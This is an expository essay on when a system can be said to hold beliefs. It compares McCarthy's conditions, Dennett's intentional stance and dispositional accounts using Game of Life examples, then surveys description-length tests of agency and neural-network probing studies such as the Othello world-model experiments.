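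A system's internal workings also matter for predicting what it will do in new situations. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Rohin Shah objects that the stance's past success does not explain why it should keep working. He is concerned about AI systems in circumstances unlike any in which people have observed them. jbkjr replies that we can require the stance to succeed in new cases too, but agrees that we need assumptions about the system's workings to explain why it would.

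### The lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers the view, which Block calls *psychologism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence. Block's example is a machine whose memory contains every sensible typed conversation up to an hour long. It finds one that starts the same way as the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but the only intelligence involved is that of the people who prepared the stored conversations. McCarthy had briefly mentioned a program of this kind in 1956.

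A Life robot could work in the same way. Suppose it views a 10-by-10 window and has a table that gives the best action for every sequence of frames. It would behave exactly like a robot that stores a record of a glider and uses that record to decide what to do. If predictable behaviour is all there is to belief, both robots believe that a glider is coming.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible frames, so sequences of only three frames would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett uses this kind of *combinatorial explosion* to argue that the brain, being finite, must use a compact, extendable system of representation. Rich and flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence that a real system is not using a table. But this does not answer Block, whose argument is about what intelligence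 consists in and requires only that such a machine be possible in principle.

McCarthy's conditions may not exclude the table either. The robot's state is its current place in the table, and a predicate could assign to each place whatever a sensible robot would believe after seeing those frames. But the person writing the predicate would have to do all the reasoning, just as someone reading the scratched rock has to run Life. Someone can remove the ordinary robot's belief about the glider by erasing one record. To remove it from the table robot, they would have to move the robot to a different place in the table, and the right place would depend on everything the robot had seen. No part of the table robot does what that record does, which is a good reason to deny that it has the belief.

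### Stored beliefs

*Representationalists* hold that believing anything means having something like that record, a stored state with the right content that plays the right role in reasoning and action. In Fodor's version, the brain contains formulas in a *language of thought*, with parts that correspond roughly to the words in a sentence. If one part of a robot's record stands for gliders and another for the upper left, the robot can reuse those parts in records about other things and places. This would explain how a finite machine could have so many different beliefs.

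Dennett expects some version of this theory to prove correct, but warns against treating it as obvious. The claim that talk about beliefs picks out a real pattern in people's behaviour is empirical, and so is the separate claim that a matching pattern of formulas in the brain produces that pattern.

Dennett later used printed dots to show how the first claim could be true without the second. He began with black dots scattered around five evenly spaced positions, so the dark areas had blurred edges. His program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical strip at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although the program contained no instruction to draw bars. Language may similarly make beliefs and desires look sharper than they are.

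Representationalists also need to account for beliefs that people hold without having stored them. Most people believe that elephants are heavier than teacups, but few have ever thought about it. Representationalists usually answer that people can easily infer it from beliefs they have stored, and McCarthy's condition about obvious consequences has much the same effect. McCarthy does not require stored sentences in general. But if a programmer builds a machine that reasons with stored sentences, McCarthy wants a good belief predicate to ascribe those sentences to it as beliefs, and he would be embarrassed if a completely different set could be ascribed to it equally well.

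### Belief as a set of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a third position, that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in roughly the ways that people associate with that belief. He does not define belief by stored formulas or by the best predictive interpretation. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to look there when they want milk, conclude that they don't need to buy any, and feel surprised if there is none. No single disposition is essential, and circumstances can excuse exceptions. This account deals with McCarthy's example of politeness, since the polite person would speak up in other company and still has the thought in private.

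The account also allows for cases between believing and not believing. Suppose a driver has learned that a bridge is closed and says so if asked, but sets off towards it every morning. Schwitzgebel would say that the driver has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. Once we have described them, there need be no further question about whether the driver *really* believes the bridge is closed. Representationalists object that a belief should explain why someone has these dispositions, and that a set of dispositions cannot explain itself.

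The account is hard to apply to machines because its list includes feelings, and nobody knows whether a Life robot could feel surprise. If feelings were removed from the list, a robot that relies on a lookup table might count as believing as easily as one that reasons.

### Verdicts on the four systems

| System | McCarthy's conditions | Intentional stance | Stored state | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
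| Display | no beliefs | no beliefs | no beliefs | no beliefs |
| Simulator on its own | a poor case | no beliefs | no beliefs | no beliefs |
| Detector | a minimal belief, as in the thermostat | a minimal belief of little predictive use | a flag, but no reasoning | too few |
| Life robot | beliefs | beliefs, if the stance predicts it well | beliefs, if it reasons with its records | many of them, but perhaps no feelings |

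The Display clearly has no beliefs, because it does nothing with what its squares show. The Simulator meets some of McCarthy's conditions. If we say that it has a belief about whether each cell is on, its beliefs are consistent and each new set follows from the last by the Life rule. But these beliefs serve no goal, and listing them takes as long as listing the bits. A Simulator that forecasts another machine's grid and halts that machine to protect data is a better candidate for belief, since its forecasts serve a purpose.

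One predicate for the Detector might assign the belief that there is a glider and the goal of stopping gliders. Another might assign the belief that five cells are on in one of sixteen arrangements, and the goal of stopping those arrangements. Both account for everything the Detector does. A glider always has one of the arrangements, so the second belief follows obviously from the first, and under McCarthy's rule the Detector believes only the second. If someone adds the sixth cell, the flag would then not be a false belief.

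The intentional stance also predicts the Detector poorly. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, the Detector gave 198 false alarms and missed five gliders, so someone who predicts a halt whenever there is a glider will be wrong 203 times. Someone who predicts that the Detector will never halt will be wrong the 293 times that it does, which is not much worse. Someone who takes the design stance and checks the copied frame for a match will always be right.

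Whether the Life robot believes anything depends on its program. If it places an eater whenever a certain signal arrives, it is hardly more of a believer than the Detector. We could test this by adding a record that an eater is already in the glider's path and seeing whether the robot still places another. We could also change its goal, so that it needs the glider to get through, and see whether it clears the path. If the record of the glider stays the same while the robot's actions change sensibly with its other records and goals, there is a good case that it believes a glider is coming. Someone who thinks belief requires feelings could still disagree.

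## Comparing a belief explanation with a mechanical one in numbers

Accurate predictions are not enough to justify a belief explanation, because an explanation with a separate belief for every occasion could predict everything correctly. A fair comparison must also penalize longer explanations, as Dennett's test for patterns does. Bayes' rule can combine accuracy and length.

### A hundred moves

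Suppose that on each of 100 occasions a Life robot either places an eater or does not. An observer predicts its choices from its supposed beliefs about gliders and its goal of protecting its memory, giving each prediction a probability of 95%. The observer is right 95 times. Recording an event of probability *p* ideally takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a correct prediction costs 0.074 bits and a wrong one costs 4.32:

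95 × 0.074 + 5 × 4.32 ≈ 28.6 bits

The rival explanation is that the robot's choices are like tosses of a fair coin. Describing the moves this way takes one bit each, or 100 bits in total, so the belief explanation needs 71.4 fewer bits.

It also takes longer to state, say by 60 bits. A common choice of prior gives an explanation that takes ℓ bits to state a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Bayes' rule then becomes a subtraction:

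log₂(odds for the belief explanation) = bits saved − extra bits to state it = 71.4 − 60 = 11.4

The odds are 2^11.4, or about 2,600 to 1 in favour of the belief explanation.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this kind of calculation to compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a rule that maps its inputs and past outputs to its next output. An *agent* chooses outputs that serve a goal, given a model of its surroundings. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many particular devices or agents. If the two start out equally likely, then:

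P(agent | outputs) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device averages give to the observed outputs.

The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. That gives 24 situations and so 4²⁴ possible error-free rules. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and takes the shortest route, apart from some proportion of mistakes. Nobody knows that proportion in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over all possible values. Doing the same for the Life robot, instead of assuming 95% accuracy, would increase the number of bits needed to encode its moves from 28.6 to 32.8 and reduce the odds to about 145 to 1.

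The table gives their results for six paths, converted to bits:

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device, by 28 bits |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | device, by 37 bits |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | agent, by 10 bits |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | agent, by 17 bits |
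| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 | agent, by 49 bits |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | device, by 4 bits |

(For the wall-follower, the paper lists a margin of only 25 bits, which does not match its own two costs.)

These verdicts depend on which agents and devices are allowed. The wall-follower might have the goal of avoiding walls, but the only goals allowed were balloons. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals for that path. Without switching, the agent hypothesis needs 133 bits, 40 more than the device hypothesis. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would take exactly 200 bits, fewer than either hypothesis needs.

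The tests also give every agent a correct map of the grid, so they compare goals but don't check whether a false belief would explain a path better. The general method does allow for agents with imperfect models of their surroundings.

A high score also doesn't reveal what is inside the system. The experimenter supplied the triangle's moves, so the triangle had neither a rule nor a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to behavioural accounts of agency because behaviour can mislead people about internal mechanisms. A Life robot that used a lookup table would score the same as one that reasoned. Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system can invite the intentional stance. Their example is the move-proposing network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A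 mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### What more data can settle

The Life robot's odds of 2,600 to 1 hold for one observer. Suppose another observer's language makes the belief explanation 12 bits longer. Its extra length is then 72 bits, slightly more than the 71.4 bits it saves, so the coin leads by about 1.6 to 1. One more move at the average saving would put the belief explanation ahead. After another 100 moves at the same accuracy, it has saved 142.7 bits and leads by 70.7 bits.

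Prior odds work in the same way. Someone who thinks a belief explanation is 1,000 times less likely than its length suggests gives it a penalty of about 10 bits, which takes 14 more moves to make up. Both disagreements amount to a fixed number of bits, while the saving from the belief explanation grows by 0.71 bits a move.

The saving per move depends on the baseline, and a coin is a weak one. Suppose the mechanical explanation is instead that the robot places an eater whenever a certain signal arrives. If this rule makes exactly the same predictions as the belief explanation but takes 10 fewer bits to state, its total description will be 10 bits shorter however many moves people record. For an observer whose language adds 12 bits to the signal rule, the belief explanation will always be 2 bits shorter. More moves of the same kind cannot settle this disagreement, but a case in which the predictions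 differ could, such as one where another robot warns this one about a glider and the usual signal never arrives.

More data can also count against the belief explanation, because enough data will favour the most accurate explanation, whether or not it mentions beliefs. An outsider who applied the Life rule to every cell of the robot would predict its moves perfectly, saving the 0.29 bits per move that the belief explanation still needs. Describing a robot of 10¹³ cells might take 10¹³ bits, so the physical explanation would need fewer bits in total after about 3.5 × 10¹³ moves.

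Orseau and colleagues argue that the effect of the prior quickly vanishes if the device hypothesis includes every computable rule. This is true for predictions, but the prior can still affect whether the system is labeled an "agent" or a "device". As they point out, such a device can contain an interpreter, a program that works out what an agent would do. The device hypothesis can then match any agent with a fixed penalty for including the interpreter, so the agent hypothesis can never lead by more than that penalty. They suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which would count heavily against this imitation. But if agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent, so they propose counting the length of the goal twice to compensate. The observer has to decide whether that adjustment is fair.

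McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of beliefs and a goal makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The system need only believe that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything else. They see this as a challenge for any attempt, including Orseau and colleagues', to recognise agents by their behaviour.

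Counting the length of each explanation meets much of this challenge. The contrived belief has to specify the behaviour it explains, and specifying 100 arbitrary yes-or-no moves takes about 100 bits, so it saves nothing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system that values all outcomes equally is also consistent with any behaviour. But if every move is equally good, the explanation gives every move the same probability and needs as many bits as treating the moves as coin flips. McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't count length, and they acknowledge that it doesn't yet determine which of the permitted beliefs are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on an agent's memory or reasoning.

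### Drawing the boundary

The calculation also assumes a choice about where the system ends. If the Detector is only its program, its input is the copied frame, and the rule "halt if there is a match" predicts every halt. If the system also includes the unreliable connection, its input is the other machine's grid. Predicting halts from whether that grid contains a glider then takes about 1,430 bits over 10,000 frames, and the total keeps growing with more frames.

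The four choices therefore respond differently to evidence:

| Observer's choice | What it changes | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | a fixed number of bits | outweighs the choice if one explanation keeps predicting better |
| Description language | a fixed number of bits, if each language can translate the other | outweighs the choice if one explanation keeps predicting better |
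| Baseline | the bits saved on each move | does not remove the choice |
| System boundary | which inputs and outputs need explaining | does not remove the choice |

Abel and colleagues argue that agency is always relative to a frame, and part of that frame is a boundary. For a learning program, the boundary could include its random-number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers. The frame also specifies which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some choices lead to much better predictions than others. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose, but leave the question open.

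Even stating a glider's boundary is difficult. In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl explains that no fixed function can take the state of the whole grid and return the state of the glider. A grid can contain one glider at the top left and another at the bottom right that already has the shape and position the first will have 17 generations later. A function that tracks the first glider by its shape and position would have to return both patterns for the same grid. Someone tracking a glider therefore needs its history as well as the current grid. The boundary also moves with the glider and disappears if a collision destroys the glider. Biehl hopes to use mathematics that describes systems with changing connections, but it does not yet cover systems that appear and disappear.

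*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that requiring an external agent to separate a system from its surroundings leads to an infinite regress, presumably because something else would have to draw that agent's boundary too. This is a problem for anyone who defines agency by an observer's boundary. It doesn't affect the calculation, which gives the same result for a stated boundary no matter who drew it.

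### Assigning beliefs to a machine's states

Another approach begins inside the machine. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, assume that we know how each input changes a machine's state, and ask whether the states could stand for degrees of belief. Their interpretation has three parts: a hidden variable *h* that the beliefs are about, a model φ(*s*|*h*) of how likely each input *s* is for each value of *h*, and a map ψ(*h*|*y*) that gives each state *y* a probability distribution over *h*. In the simplest case, *h* never changes. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever input *s* takes the machine from state *y* to state *y′*:

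ψ(*h*|*y′*) = ψ(*h*|*y*) φ(*s*|*h*) / Σₖ ψ(*k*|*y*) φ(*s*|*k*)

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The new state must stand for the beliefs a perfect Bayesian reasoner would reach from the old beliefs.

One of their examples is a machine that stores a whole number *k*, adding 1 for each "+" input and subtracting 1 for each "−". Suppose that one of two biased coins produces the inputs. The first gives "+" 75% of the time and the second 25%. Each "+" then triples the odds that it is the first coin, so a consistent map is:

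ψ(first coin|*k*) = 1/(1 + 3^(−*k*))

(The formula printed in the paper contains a slip.) When *k* is 1, the machine is 75% confident that it is the first coin. If the coins instead give "+" 90% and 10% of the time, each "+" multiplies the odds by nine, and the same state stands for 90% confidence. Both mappings from states to confidence are consistent, and the counting gives no reason to prefer either.

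Uninformative maps also meet the consistency requirement. If the model gives each input the same probability whatever *h* is, no input is evidence about *h*, so a Bayesian reasoner would never change its mind. A map that assigns the same 50–50 belief to every state is then consistent for any machine. Consistency also doesn't limit what the machine does after an input that had zero probability under the belief attributed to it, because Bayes' rule would involve dividing by zero.

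Virgo and colleagues also allow the hidden variable to change between inputs, which suits the Detector. Its input is whether the copied frame contains a match. Suppose its model gives each frame a 1% chance of containing a glider and keeps the earlier rates of matches and false alarms. A raised flag must then stand for a 32% belief that there is a glider, and a lowered flag for a 0.05% belief. If the model instead gives each frame a 50% chance, the beliefs are about 98% and 5%. Both maps are consistent. Which model is correct depends on how common gliders are on the other machine, but a reasoner can update properly from a false model.

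Specifying a machine's goal can rule out some belief maps. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the machine's actions to be optimal given its supposed beliefs and goal. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state of the world.) With the earlier penalties of 100 units for missing a glider and one for halting, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a glider is above 1%, provided a halt doesn't affect later frames. The first map passes because the Detector halts when the chance is 32% and carries on when it is 0.05%. The second fails because it puts the chance at 5% when the flag is down, and the Detector should halt then but doesn't. But if the penalty for halting is ten units, the threshold rises to 10% and both maps pass, so an observer has to assign beliefs and goals together.

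Consistency is too strict in one respect, because it depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. Virgo and colleagues show that if any state can follow any other on every input, all the states must stand for the same beliefs. Stray radiation has a tiny chance of flipping the Detector's flag in either direction, so strictly speaking the Detector would have only uninformative maps. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate Bayesian reasoning, which real machines would need.

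Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extend the approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* to any system that keeps conditions within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs concern what is possible, not how probable it is. They may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model of the world. The observer chooses which conditions count as acceptable, and different choices can lead to different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues still regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system. But since every successful regulator can be interpreted this way, finding an interpretation is little evidence of belief unless it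 assigns different beliefs to different states and predicts what the system will do.

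## Finding representations inside a trained neural network

The Detector's flag is easy to find because a programmer put it there. A neural network learns from examples, and anything in it that works like a flag may consist of hundreds of numbers that no one chose. But researchers can record all of those numbers, change any of them and run the network again on the same input, which nobody can do with a brain. To test for a representation, researchers usually train a probe to read the proposed content from the network's internal state, compare the probe with controls, change the state to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match, and check whether the state can be wrong.

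### Activations and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. They are the natural candidates for vehicles, because they vary with the input and later layers use them.

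A *linear map* produces weighted sums of the numbers it receives. For example, if a layer's activations are 2, 5 and 1, the weights 3, −1 and 0 give 6 − 5 + 0 = 1. A linear probe calculates one such sum for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has at least one extra layer of its own, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with theories on which a system represents something by carrying information about it. It argues that if such a theory is right, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But probes can succeed too easily. Suppose we probe the Simulator's memory for the generation 0 glider in a particular three-by-three patch. A linear probe can add 1 for each of the glider's five cells that is on and subtract 1 for each of the other four that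 is on. The sum is 5 if the patch matches and at most 4 if it does not, so the probe is always right. Yet the glider's shape is in the probe's weights, and nothing in the Simulator responds to gliders.

### Controls for the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does itself. They studied ELMo, an early language network, using probes that read each word's part of speech from its activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*:

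| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it learned nonsense tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe predicts real tags more accurately from the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

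The glider probe does badly on a control of this kind. Its selectivity is zero, because a linear probe can recognise a patch picked at random from the 512 possible ones just as reliably, by giving a weight of 1 to the cells that should be on and −1 to the cells that should be off.

Other researchers accept the need for controls but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of any real question about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) doubts that success on random tags always comes from the probe. Its own method reached 74.48% on them, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested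 the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot is then penalised, much as a long interpretation map is.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average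 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a network genuinely encodes a property. That is fair if "encodes" means only that the property is easy to read from the activations, but the network might still not use it.

### Three requirements

Jacqueline Harding proposed three requirements in 2023 that go further. As Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, summarise them, a state represents a property in the context of a task if:

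- **Information:** the state bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state could misrepresent the property.

Probes and their controls test for information, and interventions test for use. The requirement about misrepresentation is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it from the criteria for detecting representations, arguing that misrepresentation does not explain failure by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds it redundant for its own purposes. But showing that a state carries information and is used does not settle what the state is about, as the disjunction problem showed for the Detector's flag. Anyone who proposes a content for the state has to choose between the candidates in order to say what would count as an error.

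*Representation in large language models* also objects to tying representation to a single task, because this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. The most thoroughly studied example is relevant to both objections.

### The network that learned Othello

Othello is a board game on an eight-by-eight grid. Two players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a tile's colour may change many times after someone has played there.

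In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network of the same general design as a language model to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers, each with 512 activations for every move. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which it received only as lists of tile numbers, without a board or any rules. Its first choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

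They then trained probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, while the nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7%. As a control, the same kind of nonlinear probe on an untrained network had an error rate of about 26%, so the probe could not have been working out the board by itself.

To test whether the network used the board state that the probe read, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe read a different colour for one tile, then had the network predict the next move. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the eight moves the network rated most likely and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. They tested 1,000 altered boards that could arise in a real game and 1,000 that could not. The impossible boards are the harder test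 because no training game could have contained them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a simpler reading of the same network. Their linear probes asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The error rate fell to 0.4%. They could also alter a tile by simple addition:

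x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Both teams' interventions worked:

| Change to the board | Errors per board if the activations stay the same | Errors after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
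| Flip a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Both probes read the same board, but only the one for "mine" and "yours" works as a linear map. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe needs one rule for odd turns and the opposite rule for even ones, and a weighted sum cannot switch between them. A linear probe can still tell which tiles are empty. About 53% of tiles are, so a probe that identified all of them and picked colours at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' own linear probe for black and white reached 75%.

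The network's internal workings support the "mine" and "yours" reading over the one based on colour, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two. Nanda and colleagues found components that draw only on every other move, which separates the two players' moves without reference to colour. They warn against projecting human categories onto a network, but also think that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". Their example is a network that calculates gravity and has an activation equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The same activation represents the squared distance linearly and the distance nonlinearly.

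### Whether the board can be wrong

After an intervention, the network's internal board misrepresents the game that was played, and the network chooses moves that suit the false board. This meets Harding's third requirement, though only because researchers caused the error. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc's colour in the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the change in later layers. Later layers can still draw on earlier parts of the computation that the researchers left alone. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state may count as mistaken if the rest of the system tends to correct it, and this example shows some correction.

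Errors that arise naturally would be better evidence. When the network picks an illegal move, we could check whether the move would be legal on the board that the probe reads. The network trained on random games makes few such errors, since only one in 10,000 of its first choices is illegal. Li and colleagues trained another network on human championship games, and 5.17% of its first choices were illegal, so it would be better to examine.

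The network's representation of the board also does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board in its early layers and the legal moves later. But from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. This held even when they required only 90% of the tiles to be right, or only the tiles that made the moves legal. Interventions on the board still worked in the second half of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has more than one method of finding legal moves. When few tiles are empty, most of them may be legal moves, and a shortcut could find those without the whole board.

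### What later work changed

Later work has both extended and challenged these experiments. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without supervised probes, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that the models had learned similar features. They regard this as much stronger evidence that such models learn the board.

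The similarity between models is less informative than the accuracy. Landau and Keren examine a broader claim that large models converge on the same internal structure because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They reply that two networks can organise their inputs in the same way even if nothing determines what their states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger networks have more chances to look alike by accident, and that much of the reported similarity disappeared when they corrected for this. For Othello, the interventions are therefore better evidence of content than the similarity between models.

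Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network generalises instead of reading its activations. They assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random and trained the network further on a few lists of moves, each labelled with its board's number. They then looked at what it predicted for other lists, and repeated this with many random assignments. A network that relies on the board should pass two tests:

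- Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction.
- Two lists that lead to different boards should often get different predictions.

This method works whether the network stores "black" or "mine", because it depends only on whether two boards are the same. The Othello networks did poorly. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so they made similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves.

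Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used.

This does not refute the earlier intervention results. Changing the internal board changes which moves the network picks, so the network uses the board for the task it was trained on. It apparently does not use the board as its default basis for learning something new. A network might use the board to find legal moves and then largely stop representing it, and the error rate of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe does rise from 1.7% in the second-to-last layer to 4.6% in the last. Harding's reference to a task therefore seems justified. Saying that the network represents the board when it predicts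 legal moves fits both sets of results, while saying only that it represents the board is too general.

### "Belief states"

Nanda and colleagues describe their interventions as changing the network's "belief state" of the board. In statistics and robotics, the term *belief state* has a more specific meaning. It is a probability for each possible state of something hidden, given the observations so far. Suppose a glider is equally likely to be in any of three lanes. A sensor reports the correct lane 80% of the time and each wrong lane 10% of the time. If it reports lane 1, the belief state becomes (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). If it then reports lane 2 and the glider has not changed lanes, Bayes' rule gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.06).

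With three possible lanes, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one lane. Recovering this point is a more demanding test for a probe than identifying the most likely lane. Researchers can train a linear map from a network's activations to the triangle, then check whether the points it produces for new sequences of reports match those given by Bayes' rule. If they do, the activations distinguish a confident guess from an uncertain one.

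Here, "belief" refers to the three probabilities, which summarise the past reports. The word doesn't imply that the network reasons or has goals. A network that predicts the next report as well as possible has to keep track of whatever in that summary affects the prediction, but it may not use that information for anything else. Whether any state of a network is also a belief in the everyday sense is a separate question.

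### Matching a network to an algorithm

A probe tests for one property at a time. To learn how a network solves a problem, researchers use *causal abstraction*, in which they try to match the network to a complete algorithm. They apply the test that the Simulator passed, in which changing a bit had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding cell.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it twice, first on two matching pairs and then on an input whose first pair does not match. They take the part of the activations that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and copy it from the second run into the first. If the network follows the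 algorithm, it should now compare "different" with "same" and answer "no". The percentage of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Finding the right part to copy is hard because a network rarely keeps one variable in one activation. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations into a new list of the same length. They copy some of the new numbers and then reverse the map. They usually find the map by training it until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Hewitt and Liang's worry applies here too, since the swaps' success may come from the trained map rather than the network.

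Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is serious. If alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output.
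4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input, so the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and put it in the part that researchers copy. When a swap creates a combination that no input produces, the map can convert it back into activations that give the required answer. The result is a version of Putnam's theorem that holds even when interventions must have the right effects.

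The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did worse in the third and last layer of a small network, which might suggest that the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. Nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three layers, and over 80% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

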